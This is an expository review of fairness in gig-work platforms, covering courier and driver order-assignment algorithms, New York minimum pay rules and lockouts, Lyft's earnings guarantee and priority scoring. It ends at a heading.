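If Γ is 3 and the food is always ready, this procedure gives A and B two orders each in the first hour. Over a longer period, the formula favours A, as in the earlier comparison. Their incomes, as the formula calculates them, balance when A gets seven 10-minute orders for every five 14-minute orders B gets. If the platform pays £5 per order, A then makes £11.67 an hour and B makes £8.33. To equalise real pay, the platform would need to use real pay in the formula.

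On the same records from three Indian cities, FairFoody reduced the Gini coefficient of hourly income from more than 0.5 to between 0.035 and 0.047. Deliveries took only 0.1 to 0.2 minutes longer on average, and hardly any more orders missed the 45-minute limit. The two-sided method, which was designed for taxis and does not use kitchen time, produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.32 even when Gupta and colleagues set it to consider only drivers' incomes.

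FairFoody is meant to minimise the gap between the highest and lowest earner, but this gap fell much less, by 43% to 65%. It depends on only two people, so one courier who earns nothing during a short spell online can probably keep it wide. The Gini coefficient is the better guide to what changed because it reflects everyone's income.

About three-quarters of couriers earned more than before and a quarter less. In City B, the busiest of the three cities, the number of orders over six days rose from 12 to 31 for a courier at the 25th percentile and fell from 264 to 115 for one at the 95th. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the couriers who lost income had been better at the job. The two groups' average delays differed by only 11 to 68 seconds per order, so skill does not seem to explain why some had earned so much more.

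### Work4Food and the guaranteed wage

Equal incomes can still be too low to live on. *Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the FairFoody team, proposes a method called Work4Food, which guarantees each courier a certain amount of paid work per logged-in hour and makes up any shortfall in money. If the guarantee is 15 minutes of work per hour, a courier online for 4 hours is guaranteed 60 minutes. A courier who gets only 40 minutes of work in that time is paid for the other 20.

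Work4Food is designed for platforms that promise each courier a minimum amount of paid time. It assigns orders in 3-minute batches, aiming to keep both delivery times and added pay low. Suppose an order takes 15 minutes and three couriers have each been promised 60 minutes. Giving the order to a courier who has worked 40 minutes adds nothing to the platform's costs, because the platform would have to pay for that time anyway. Giving it to one who has worked 55 minutes adds 10 paid minutes, and giving it to one who has already worked 60 adds all 15. Orders therefore tend to go to couriers who are still owed work.

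The platform also has to choose the guarantee, $g$, the promised work as a share of logged-in time. Nair and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the cheapest sensible choice is the average utilisation of all couriers. If couriers are online for 100 hours in total and there are 25 hours of work, average utilisation is 0.25.

| Guarantee, g | Pay per hour of work | Pay for 25 hours of work | Top-ups | Total cost |
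|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | £50 | £1,250 | £0 | £1,250 |
| 0.25 | £40 | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| 0.50 | £20 | £500 | £500 | £1,000 |

With a guarantee of 0.20, a courier may get only 12 minutes of work in an hour online. The platform must then pay £50 per hour of work for that courier to earn £10, and it pays that rate for all 25 hours of work, a total of £1,250. Above 0.25, the total stays at £1,000, which is the minimum wage for every hour online. But some couriers may then do much more work than others for the same pay, so Nair and colleagues prefer 0.25.

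They also tested a version that predicts how much work each courier will get from when and where the courier logs in, how many others are online and how many orders are coming in. The platform can then make each courier a different promise, or refuse a log-in if it expects to miss the minimum. Individual promises raised the Gini coefficient in City B from 0.11 to 0.33, because couriers in quiet places and hours were promised less. Refusing log-ins reduced top-ups by up to 70%, partly by leaving some couriers with no income.

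### Why equality raised the bill

Nair and colleagues compared FairFoody and Work4Food with FoodMatch, the method built only for speed, on orders from City B.

| | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of hourly income | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average delivery time, minutes | 15.91 | 16.08 | 16.68 |
| Average work per courier, hours | 2.31 | 3.26 | 2.19 |
| Carbon dioxide, tonnes | 245 | 364 | 239 |
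| Cost, million pay units | 1.75 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

In this comparison, couriers receive the same rate for all working time, including the ride to the restaurant and any wait there. Under FairFoody they worked 41% more to deliver the same orders, so the platform also paid 41% more. Nair and colleagues attribute the increase to sending couriers from further away. The same effect appears in the two-courier example, where the platform pays for 40 minutes of work when A takes all four orders and 48 minutes when A and B alternate.

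Bundling is probably another reason. Dividing total work by the average number of daily orders gives about 12 minutes of work per order under FoodMatch and between 16 and 17 under FairFoody. Yet the average delivery took about 16 minutes under both, which suggests that couriers often carried several orders at once under FoodMatch and seldom did under FairFoody. Separate orders are easier to share out, and Gupta and colleagues found that more bundling made incomes less equal.

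The extra 41% goes to couriers, although they also buy more fuel. If the platform paid per order instead, its total payments would stay the same and couriers would do the extra riding without extra pay. How a platform pays therefore largely determines who bears the cost of equalising earnings.

Work4Food kept the cost down because it counts work as well as income. Its cost of 1.85 million includes 0.21 million in top-ups and 1.64 million for work, while the figures for the other two methods exclude top-ups. When Nair and colleagues applied the same guarantee to all three, FoodMatch became the most expensive because it left many couriers with so little work that the platform owed them large top-ups. Work4Food was up to 25% cheaper than the others. Equal shares can be expensive for a platform that pays only for work, but save money for one that must also pay for standby time.

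### FairAssign and the daily draw for zones

In *FairAssign*, Singh, Das and Chakraborty (2023) criticise FairFoody and Work4Food, two earlier methods that one of them had helped to develop, because nobody had consulted the couriers. They worry that FairFoody may make couriers travel around the city with no food to carry, and that Work4Food takes away couriers' control over when they work.

Researchers interviewed 30 delivery drivers in two Indian cities, all men in their twenties and thirties. Each had chosen a zone when he joined and could collect orders only there. The drivers knew little about incomes in distant parts of the city and mostly compared themselves with people in neighbouring zones. Twenty-six did not object to changing zones from day to day, as long as the new zone was fairly close to home and the platform paid for the journey. The other four worried about losing orders while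 they learned a new area.

FairAssign gives couriers who live near each other similar chances of working in each zone. Each courier has a fixed probability of being assigned to each zone, and a daily random draw decides where they work. The method adds up the absolute differences between two couriers' probabilities, halves the sum, and requires the result to be no larger than a measure of how far apart they live. If one courier has a 70% chance of the busy zone and a 30% chance of the quiet one, and a neighbour has 60% and 40%, the result is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Of the probabilities that meet this condition, FairAssign uses those that minimize travel to the zones.

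Each zone also has a minimum and a maximum number of couriers, so the platform can't draw each courier's zone separately. If four couriers had to be split evenly between two zones, separate coin tosses would do this in only 6 of 16 cases. FairAssign links the draws so that every zone always stays within its limits, without changing any courier's chance of being assigned to a given zone. FoodMatch then assigns the orders.

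The guarantee applies to chances, not incomes, so one neighbour may still draw the busy zone more often than another in a given week. The table shows the Gini coefficient of income in the simulations, with the increase in average distance compared with FoodMatch in brackets.

| City | FoodMatch | FairAssign | FairFoody |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.370 | 0.302 (3%) | 0.137 (35%) |
| B | 0.210 | 0.162 (11%) | 0.160 (30%) |
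| C | 0.218 | 0.197 (4%) | 0.124 (24%) |

In City B, FairAssign made incomes about as equal as FairFoody did while adding roughly a third as much extra distance, but it achieved little in City C.

The size of the problem is also somewhat uncertain, because estimates of it differ widely. For FoodMatch in City B, Gupta and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.51, Nair and colleagues 0.63, and Singh and colleagues only 0.21. The three teams used overlapping data but different days and set-ups. Singh and colleagues' figure is for total income, which one would normally expect to be less equal than hourly income. FairFoody narrows the differences in earnings in all three studies, but the reduction in the Gini coefficient in City B ranges from 0.05 to 0.54.

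Some researchers propose relocating individual workers based on their earnings. Makhdomi and Gillani (2024), in *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing*, point out that giving low earners priority does little for them in a quiet area, where even the best available routes are poor. Their method sends these drivers to areas with higher predicted passenger demand. In simulations using data from New York and Washington, it improved both equality and efficiency compared with earlier methods.

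### What theorists have proved

Simulations only show how a method performs on particular orders. Some theorists have proved limits that hold for any sequence of jobs, but they simplify the work a great deal to do so.

Daneshvaramoli, Karisani and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in the k-Server Problem*, study a classic problem in which $k$ servers move around a map to meet requests and try to travel as little as possible in total. The servers could be couriers. The researchers call a solution fair if no server travels more than

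$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\text{total distance}}{k} + \beta.$$

If ten couriers travel 1,000 km between them and α is 1.1, none may travel more than 110 km plus a fixed allowance, β.

When the requests are known in advance, a method by Daneshvaramoli and colleagues can turn any optimal plan into a fair one, with α as close to 1 as desired, and the added travel does not grow with the number of requests. The busiest and the least busy server trade places at a well-chosen moment and take over each other's later jobs. In the two-courier example, A could take the first two orders and then trade waiting places with B, who would take the other two. Each would earn £10, and every pick-up would take 2 minutes instead of an average of 4. The only drawback is the ride between the two waiting places, which would probably be unpaid.

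When requests arrive one at a time, random trades of this kind also work with high probability. The trades become rarer as the total distance grows, so the distance they add becomes negligible. Daneshvaramoli and colleagues leave open whether a method without randomness can do as well on every map.

Their definition limits how much anyone travels but doesn't ensure that everyone gets work. With an α of 1.1, nine out of ten couriers could travel 110 km each and the tenth only 10 km. The definition is also based on travel, which matches income only if the platform pays by distance.

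Borst, Shahkarami and Vaish (2026), in *Fair Division Meets Scheduling*, look at the number of jobs instead. Each job has a fixed start and end, and no worker can do two at once. The assignment must be envy-free up to one item, meaning that no worker would prefer another's set of jobs once one job is removed from it. If all jobs have the same value, any two workers' job counts differ by at most one.

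The platform may have to turn down jobs to meet this standard. Suppose one job lasts from 6 to 9 p.m. and three one-hour jobs run back to back over the same period. Two workers can do all four if one takes the long job and the other takes the three short ones, but job counts of 1 and 3 don't meet the standard. A schedule that does meet it completes at most three of the jobs.

Borst and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all the jobs in advance never has to give up more than a third of them to make its schedule fair. If jobs arrive one at a time, the best unfair schedule can contain up to $2 - 1/m$ times as many jobs as the fair one, where $m$ is the number of workers. With ten workers the ratio is 1.9, so the platform could lose 47% of the jobs. In tests on real scheduling data, the ratio never exceeded 1.306, a loss of about 23%. The method for jobs that arrive one at a time may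 also cancel a job already under way, which would rarely be practical with a passenger in the car.

Equal job counts are also a rather poor measure of fairness for workers, because they treat the three-hour job in the example the same as a one-hour job. If pay depends on time, the worker with one job earns as much as the worker with three, so the original schedule was already fair.

By contrast, *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (2020) found that in a much simpler market, an algorithm can meet the same envy standard while maximizing the total value of the matches in every round. The model assumes that the worker and customer in each match value it equally and that only two values are possible. Jobs in the model also do not overlap, so a long job can't stop a worker from taking several short ones.

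### Assignment by language models

*LLM-ODDR* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to assign rides. The model first scores each ride using the fare, the passenger's waiting time and demand at the destination. It then receives a list of nearby drivers with their earnings, completed rides and idle time, along with an instruction to consider fairness among drivers. The method has no formula for defining fairness or weighing it against revenue, so it guarantees nothing about incomes. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may give different answers to the same input and sometimes makes implausible decisions.

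The researchers tested the method on Manhattan taxi trips from July 2015. With 100 simulated drivers, a language model fine-tuned for the task brought in 3.7% more revenue than the best method without a language model. The evidence on fairness is weaker. They compared drivers' incomes only among language models, and only in this small simulation, where drivers served about a third of the requests. When demand is that high, incomes tend to be fairly equal under almost any rule.

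The large models took 17 to 30 seconds for each round of decisions, whereas Lyft matches a new batch every few seconds. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well be fast enough. Even with a faster model, a platform would still need a definition of fairness that people outside the company could check.

### If workers respond to the new rule

The simulations assume that workers keep the same hours and accept whatever the platform assigns. Gupta and colleagues replay recorded data and change only who gets each order. Work4Food needs couriers to say how long they will stay online, and the theorists treat workers as machines that never refuse. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (Xu and Xu, 2020) does allow riders to cancel on drivers because of characteristics such as race or gender, but it fixes the chance of acceptance for each combination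 of driver and rider, so behaviour never changes.

Under FairFoody, refusing an order could become a good strategy. A courier who refuses a poor order has a lower hourly income than one who accepts it, and so moves up the queue for the next order. The platform can prevent this by counting a refused order as completed, but it then has to decide which refusals are reasonable. Longer pick-ups would also make refusals more common, especially where couriers earn a fixed amount per order. If B refuses every order that is 6 minutes away, A still gets all four orders, and each customer waits a little longer.

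Workers might also change their hours. In the earlier example of free log-in, 20 couriers shared 40 orders an hour and averaged £10 an hour. Someone at the edge of the city who can expect only £3 under the nearest-courier rule may not bother to log in. If the platform equalised incomes, five such people might join, and the average would fall to £8. Couriers would also have less reason to wait near restaurants, since a good position would no longer bring them more orders. If they spread out, deliveries would slow by more than the simulations suggest.

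A guarantee gives people an even stronger reason to log in, because it pays for standby time. In the example with 100 hours online, another 20 hours with no new orders would raise the platform's cost from £1,000 to £1,200. A courier could also stay online and refuse every order, unless the guarantee required accepting them. Platforms that offer guarantees are therefore likely to restrict log-ins as well.

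It is less clear who would leave. Gupta and colleagues argue that their method, FairFoody, makes it easier to keep couriers because three-quarters of them gain. Sühr and colleagues expect that sharing out jobs would discourage drivers from switching to rival apps. But the quarter who lose under FairFoody include the couriers who had delivered the most orders, and a platform might struggle at busy times if many of them left. The gains in practice would probably be smaller than those in the simulations.

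None of these studies reports that a platform has adopted its method, though platforms may use something similar without announcing it. *Fairness Engineering in the Algorithmic Management of Platform Work* (Grenzebach, Schneiß and colleagues, 2025) compared four approaches to fairness in food delivery and called for research on their long-term effects. A trial of a few weeks could miss much of workers' response, because they need time to notice a new rule and adjust their hours.

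## Guaranteed minimum pay and limits on who may log in

A city or platform can also guarantee a minimum level of pay without changing how orders are shared. This fits the view, known as sufficiency, that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If £12 an hour is enough, two couriers who earn £13 and £30 have no complaint, but two who earn £11 each do. Under a rule of equal hourly income, the courier earning £13 would have a complaint and the two earning £11 would not.

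Sufficiency has practical advantages. Nobody has to judge why one courier earns more than another, and the platform can keep sending the nearest courier. Deciding what counts as enough, and over what period, is harder. A minimum of £12 an hour guarantees £480 to someone who works 40 hours, £60 to someone who works 5, and nothing to someone who cannot log in.

New York City sets separate minimums for drivers and couriers. In its *Notice of Adoption* (2025), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection justifies the courier minimum partly by couriers' need to cover housing, food and other basic necessities. The department starts from roughly what an employee would receive and adds allowances for injuries and expenses. It bases the expense allowance on an electric bicycle, which cost $2.26 an hour to run in the original calculation. The same method gives $3.49 for a car, so couriers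 who drive keep less of the minimum after expenses.

### Why platforms limit log-ins when they must pay for waiting

In the earlier example of 40 orders an hour at £5 each, the platform pays couriers £200 in total, whether 10 are online or 50. With a minimum of £12 per logged-in hour, £200 covers 16 couriers. A seventeenth raises the bill to £204, and each one after that adds £12 while the number of orders stays at 40.

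The platform therefore saves money by refusing some log-ins, as Work4Food did in simulations. The couriers who remain spend less time waiting. How much the platform saves depends on how the minimum pay rule treats waiting time, and New York's two rules differ on this.

### The pay formula for drivers

The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) sets a minimum for each Uber or Lyft trip. It pays for waiting indirectly, by dividing the rates for miles and minutes by utilisation:

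$$\text{minimum pay} = \frac{\text{mile rate} \times \text{miles}}{\text{distance utilisation}} + \frac{\text{minute rate} \times \text{minutes}}{\text{time utilisation}}.$$

Time utilisation here is the share of all drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger. The drive to the pick-up doesn't count as time with a passenger, so this share is lower than utilisation as defined earlier. Distance utilisation is the same share measured in miles. If drivers carry passengers for only half of their logged-in time, dividing the per-minute trip rate by 0.5 doubles it, which makes up for the time without a passenger.

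TLC's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) sets time utilisation at 53.3% and distance utilisation at 68.5%. With these included, drivers of ordinary cars have been due at least 1.283 dollars per mile and 0.681 dollars per minute since March 2026, according to TLC's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026). The underlying rates are about 0.879 and 0.363 dollars. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the minimum in dollars is

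$$\frac{0.879 \times 7.5}{0.685} + \frac{0.363 \times 30}{0.533} \approx 9.62 + 20.43 = 30.05.$$

Without the utilisation terms, the same trip would pay about 17.48 dollars. The other 12.57 dollars cover the time and miles that drivers typically spend without a passenger.

### Why Uber and Lyft locked drivers out

Until 2025, the formula used a single utilisation rate for time and distance, which the TLC reviewed every January. If the industry's actual rate in the previous calendar year was at least 53%, the formula divided by 58%. If it was lower, the formula divided by the actual rate. A trip worth 20 dollars before the adjustment therefore paid at least 34.48 dollars if utilisation had been 53%. If it had been 52.9%, the minimum was 37.81 dollars, almost 10% higher, for the whole year.

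Industry utilisation was close to this threshold, at 53.3%, from May 2023 to April 2024, when the companies were not restricting log-ins. The companies could raise it by keeping idle drivers offline. For example, if drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 520 of them, utilisation is 52%, and removing 19 idle hours raises it to 53%.

Uber and Lyft restricted log-ins in 2019 and again in 2024. David Do, then chair of the TLC, testified that the main purpose in 2024 was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate" (citymeetings.nyc, *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*, 2025). The threshold gave the companies a clear reason to do this. The TLC had expected them to raise utilisation mainly by taking on fewer new drivers, but they kept recruiting and restricted drivers who were already working. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income (TLC, *February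 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review*, 2026).

In June 2025, the city replaced the annual calculation with the two fixed rates, which the TLC can change only after public consultation. A company must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before blocking them from working on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must normally keep the app open to them for 16 hours, which allows for a long break between the morning and evening rush hours. It can still block drivers without notice for reasons such as missing licences, misconduct or refusing too many trips. Each breach carries a $500 fine.

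According to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working*, these limits mattered more to many drivers than the accompanying pay rise. The companies argued that the rules interfered with how they run their businesses, and Lyft warned of higher fares, fewer rides and too many drivers. The TLC replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing sufficient evidence for them. It also pointed out that the notice rules "do not mandate platform access", so a company can still exclude a driver if it gives three days' notice.

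Holding the rates fixed made drivers' access to the app more secure, because it removed the companies' main reason for lockouts. It also left drivers less protected against overcrowding, because the companies lost much of their reason to keep them busy. If the share of time with passengers fell from 53.3% to 45%, drivers would earn about 16% less per logged-in hour from the minute rate, and the companies would pay no more per trip until the TLC revised the formula.

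The new formula also shifted pay from drivers with faster trips to drivers with slower ones. TLC's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that in August 2025 the rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, while the rate per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659. Trips faster than about 19 miles an hour therefore have a lower minimum than before. The minimum for 20 miles in 30 minutes fell from $46.43 to $44.59, which supports the complaints about long trips that drivers submitted to TLC's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025).

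### The minimum for couriers

New York City's minimum pay for couriers is now $22.13 an hour before tips, according to *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (NYC Mayor's Office). The city began enforcing the minimum at a lower rate in December 2023, and it lets platforms choose between two ways to meet it.

Under the standard method, a platform's total pay to its couriers must at least equal the minimum rate multiplied by all their logged-in time. Under the alternative method, it pays only for trip time, which runs from accepting an order to completing it. The rate for trip time is the minimum divided by 60%, or $36.88 an hour. A platform can normally use this method only when utilisation is at least 53%.

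The standard method gives platforms a strong reason to limit the time couriers spend waiting. If couriers spend 44% of their logged-in time on trips, each hour on trips costs the platform at least $50.30. At 80%, the cost is $27.66.

However, the standard method guarantees the full rate only on average. Each courier is entitled to the minimum rate for their time on trips, but not for their time waiting. Suppose two couriers are each online for an hour, one with 50 minutes on trips and the other with 30. The platform owes them 44.26 dollars in total, but it could pay the busier courier 33.19 dollars and the other 11.07. On a strict sufficiency view, this is a serious gap because the second courier gets half the minimum for an hour of being available.

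DCWP compared the last full quarter before enforcement with the second quarter of 2025. The figures are weekly averages.

| | July to September 2023 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers who did at least one trip | 75,865 | 71,404 |
| Couriers who logged in but did no trips | 31,066 | 2,446 |
| Standby hours | 1,050,727 | 260,349 |
| Hours on trips | 814,692 | 1,026,401 |
| Deliveries | 2,632,903 | 3,270,585 |
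| Platform pay per logged-in hour, dollars | 5.05 | 21.04 |
| Tips per logged-in hour, dollars | 5.43 | 2.99 |

Utilisation rose from 44% to 80%, and hourly income including tips rose from 10.48 to 24.03 dollars. Customers paid 2.06 dollars more in fees per delivery and restaurants 0.52 dollars more. After paying couriers, the platforms kept 4.37 dollars of these fees per delivery, down from 6.48.

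These comparisons over time have no control group, and demand for deliveries was growing. The data also count people once for each app they use. An hour logged in to two apps counts as two hours, so hourly pay looks lower than it is. The city expected the minimum to lead fewer couriers to use several apps. If it did, the true rise in hourly pay was smaller than the table suggests, and some of the apparent departures were couriers who only stopped using a second app. Still, double counting is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in platform pay.

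Lower tips cancelled out about a third of the additional pay. When enforcement began, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to a screen that customers saw only after delivery. The city has required a tipping option at or before checkout since January 2026. DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026) found that average tips rose from 1.18 to 2.29 dollars per delivery within weeks, still below the 3.66 dollars of November 2023. Hourly income including tips has since reached 27.32 dollars.

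Couriers' access to the apps fell most in the first year. DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* shows that the number of couriers doing trips in an average week fell from 78,000 in late 2023 to about 60,000 in late 2024, and average hours fell from 17.3 to 15.2. Both had largely recovered by mid-2025, as orders grew. Platforms let couriers book shifts but limited log-ins outside them. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery worker minimum wage brings order to industry data shows* (2024) reported that DoorDash and Grubhub had also introduced opaque systems for judging workers.

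Since January 2026, the minimum has also covered grocery couriers on Instacart and Shipt. Both companies asked the city not to count waiting time, arguing that their couriers choose jobs from an open list and so are never on call. Instacart couriers told the city that they drive to busy shops and wait 10 to 15 minutes in slow areas for an acceptable job, watching the list because other couriers may take the job first. The city concluded that this was no different from other waiting, which seems right, since the companies benefit from having couriers close to the shops. The city gave the companies until July to start paying for waiting time, and they said they would limit log-ins in response.

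Some platforms have also paid less than the law requires. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery workers* reports that, according to the city, the delivery app Motoclick admitted paying $3.67 to $4.67 an hour in May 2026. In September, DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement over underpaid and late wages, according to Peterson (2026) in *New York protects gig workers. California does not*.

### Lyft's guarantee

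In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed that drivers would receive at least 70% of what their passengers pay each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If a driver's passengers pay $1,000 after those fees and the driver has earned $660, Lyft adds $40. The app also began to show what each passenger paid and how much Lyft kept.

This guarantee doesn't set an hourly minimum. The driver in the example gets 700 dollars whether they worked 20 hours that week or 50, which works out to 35 or 14 dollars an hour. Lyft also has no new reason to limit log-ins, because extra waiting time doesn't increase what it owes.

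*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) estimates the policy's effects from its staggered introduction at Lyft. Los Angeles was among the first markets, and two neighbouring markets followed three months later. Any driver who ended a trip in Los Angeles during those months was covered from then on, wherever they drove. The researchers followed 75,482 drivers for 25 weeks and made four comparisons. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

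| Comparison group | Drivers | Change in weekly hours | Change in hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar drivers not yet covered | 55,219 | +33% | +75% |
| Drivers working just outside the Los Angeles boundary | 9,040 | +19% | +35% |
| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | +22% | +67% |
| The same drivers a year earlier, Los Angeles only | 1,335 | +9% | +18% |

The comparison in the last row is probably the most reliable. In the first two comparisons, a driver joins the covered group by completing a trip, while the comparison group can include people who have stopped driving. This could produce a difference even if the policy had no effect. The last comparison avoids much of this problem by using drivers who worked in both years and were covered by the policy from its first week.

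Even these results provide little information about hourly income. Lyft's data did not show when drivers were waiting, so the hours counted run only from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. The averages also appear to count weeks without trips as zeros, so part of the rise in hourly earnings may come from people driving in more weeks rather than from higher pay per hour.

The effect of the guarantee is also hard to separate from that of the new information. Drivers who had received at least 70% in every earlier week had little to gain from the guarantee, yet their hours rose by 31%, compared with 42% for the others. Li and colleagues suggest that transparency may have mattered more than the guarantee, but remaining differences between the groups could also explain the result. They are still investigating how many of the extra hours came from rival apps.

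One study concludes that guarantees by platforms may be a viable substitute for minimum pay laws. It doesn't test this, because it measures neither pay for waiting time nor how a legal minimum would have worked in the same market. The study provides some evidence that drivers welcomed the policy, but guaranteeing drivers a share of fares cannot ensure that anyone earns enough.

### Who is responsible for lost access?

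Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry group, argues against New York's minimum pay for couriers in *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026). It accepts that active couriers earn much more, but argues that the minimum achieved this by excluding others, especially people who wanted a few hours of work at short notice. At one point, Uber Eats reported more than 27,000 people on its New York waitlist. The group adds that women may lose most, because many of them do gig work for its flexibility.

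The concern about part-time workers is reasonable, but the numbers behind it are weaker than they look. Chamber of Progress says New York locked out 28,000 workers. The city's data show a similar fall in the number of couriers who logged in to an app during a week but made no trips and so earned nothing on it. Waitlists also include people who had never delivered before. There is no direct evidence on whether the people who lost access in New York were mainly women or part-timers.

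Defenders of the minimum reply that platforms choose how to respond. They can recruit fewer people, accept a lower margin, or pay workers for the waiting time that makes fast delivery possible. Documented's *City Data Shows Success of NY Minimum Wage for App Workers* reports that couriers and their advocates have similarly welcomed the minimum while calling for an end to lockouts. But unless customers or the platform pay more, someone has to limit how many workers are online.

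Seattle's experience suggests that raising pay per task is not enough to raise monthly earnings. According to research summarised by Chamber of Progress, the city's 2024 law more than doubled base pay per task, from 5.37 to 12.52 dollars. But tips fell, the number of tasks dropped by at least 20% within three months, and monthly earnings did not rise significantly in the long run. This may be because a platform that pays a minimum per task pays nothing extra when workers wait longer, so more people can log in and share fewer tasks.

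The evidence from Seattle is disputed. DoorDash cites a Carnegie Mellon study of about 3,700 workers, but the city's labour office objects that they were self-selected, worked more than most and made up only about 4% of the workforce, as GeekWire reports. The University of Washington's *Research Update* (2026) notes that the number of active workers grew by 2.8% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. Both quarters came after the law took effect, so the increase does not show how many people the law excluded at the start.

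### How to share limited places

New York's rules do not cover who should get the available places. Suppose 20 couriers each want to work the same 30 hours a week, and the platform has room for 12 at a time. Each courier online earns £16.67 an hour, as in the earlier shift-booking example, so the group earns £6,000 a week.

| Rule | Hours per courier | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | 30 for the twelve longest-serving, 0 for the rest | £500 or nothing |
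| Weekly lottery | 30 for twelve chosen at random, 0 for the rest | £500 or nothing, £300 on average |
| Rotation | 18 for everyone | £300 |

Seniority protects people who have arranged their lives around the work, perhaps by buying a vehicle, but newcomers may never get in, however much they need the money. New York's cap on for-hire vehicle licences has a similar effect. It has also pushed more drivers into renting. The TLC puts the cost of a petrol car at 1.028 dollars per mile if rented and 0.753 if owned, but the pay formula allows 0.850 for both.

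A weekly lottery gives every courier the same chance of work, but each has a 16% chance of getting none in any given fortnight. Drawing separately for each hour would even out incomes but leave couriers with scattered hours that are hard to plan around. Rotation gives a steadier income and makes it easier to take a second job.

Sufficiency does not always favour rotation. If a courier needs £300 a week, rotation gives everyone enough. If a courier needs £400, rotation leaves all 20 short, while the same £6,000 could give 15 couriers £400 each and the other five nothing. Someone who wants as many people as possible to have enough would then exclude the five, but someone who gives priority to the worst off would keep all 20 at £300, unless those excluded could easily find other work.

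Advance booking lets couriers choose their hours and know their schedule, but the platform still has to decide who books first. Many systems rank workers by their record. A platform could instead rotate the booking order and limit each person's hours when too many people want to work. This seems the best of these options for couriers who want similar hours, though it would be hard on those who need a full-time income.

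Sharing places more widely would considerably reduce current couriers' hours and pay. In mid-2025, New York's couriers averaged 17.4 logged-in hours a week. If 27,000 more people had shared the same hours, the average would have fallen to about 12.8, and each current courier would have lost roughly $110 a week. The platform would also have to stop recruiting at some point. If the group of 20 couriers in the example grew to 40, rotation would give each of them 9 hours and £150 a week.

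## Priority for workers with long hours or high scores

A platform can rank workers by a priority score based on their record, instead of rotating places or holding a lottery. Some platforms use these scores to decide who books shifts first, but the most detailed evidence on pay comes from two studies of how platforms assign individual jobs. One covers a ride-hailing platform whose score rewards hours worked, and the other covers a freight platform that favours experienced drivers with good records.

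Both studies are relevant to the flexibility penalty, in which workers who choose short or irregular hours earn less per hour than others for work of the same quality. Even when everyone gets the same rate per job, this penalty can arise if the platform gives some workers more jobs per hour than others.

### A score that adds up hours

Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a large Asian ride-hailing company that they call Platform X. It normally offers each ride to drivers within three kilometres of the passenger, and among them it favours those with higher scores. A driver's score is the total number of points earned over the previous thirty days for hours spent carrying passengers. An hour earns more points at certain times, which in 2018 were midday (10 a.m. to 4 p.m.) and the night from 7 p.m.

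The app shows drivers the formula, their score and how they rank. In one example, a driver has 236.6 points, a higher score than 66% of drivers in the city. The text below this reads, "the higher the score, the higher priority you will have in order assignment".

A driver who earns 8 points every day has 30 × 8 = 240 points over a thirty-day window. If the driver takes ten days off, only 20 days in the window count, and the score falls to 160. It stays at 160 for about three weeks after the driver returns, because each new working day replaces an old one. The score starts to rise only when the days off drop out of the window, and it takes thirty days of work to get back to 240.

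Chen and colleagues estimate that each additional point is associated with 0.0149 more units of local currency per hour, so a score 80 points lower goes with earning about 1.2 units less per hour. Average earnings are about 50 units an hour, or roughly 8 dollars. If the estimate reflects the effect of the score itself, a driver who works eight hours a day loses about 240 units in the month after the break because of the lower score, or roughly five hours' earnings. The ten days off had already cost about 4,000 units in lost work, so the lower score adds about 6% to the cost of the break.

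### Why priority is cheaper than higher pay

Platform X wants drivers to work at times when many would rather not. It could raise pay at those times, as surge pricing does, but it would have to pay the higher rate to every driver working then. If it passed the cost on to passengers, the higher fares would also deter some of them.

Priority lets the platform reward work in one hour with better jobs in another. Suppose drivers earn £12 an hour both in the morning and at midday, and more drivers want to work in the morning than there are jobs for. One driver would work for as little as £6 an hour in the morning but wants at least £16 at midday. If the platform promises morning jobs to those who also work at midday, this driver accepts, because earning £6 above their minimum in the morning outweighs earning £4 below it at midday. The promise costs the platform nothing, because someone would have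 done the morning jobs anyway, but drivers who work only in the morning wait longer for jobs.

Chen and colleagues give a numerical example with an easy period, when drivers will work for any pay, and a hard period, when they have other things to do. The platform keeps half of each fare. The last three rows show totals for both periods. "Gain" means the benefit to each side beyond the least it would have accepted.

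| | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fare in the hard period | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| Driver's pay per ride in the hard period | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| Rides in the hard period | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| Platform's profit | 23.61 | 25.00 |
| Passengers' gain | 18.06 | 25.00 |
| Drivers' gain | 18.06 | 12.50 |

Passengers benefit most, because fares fall and more rides take place. Drivers as a group lose almost a third of their gain, even though they do more work. The method depends on having too many drivers in the easy period, because priority in the morning would be worthless if every driver who logged in got a job straight away.

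### What favoured drivers earn

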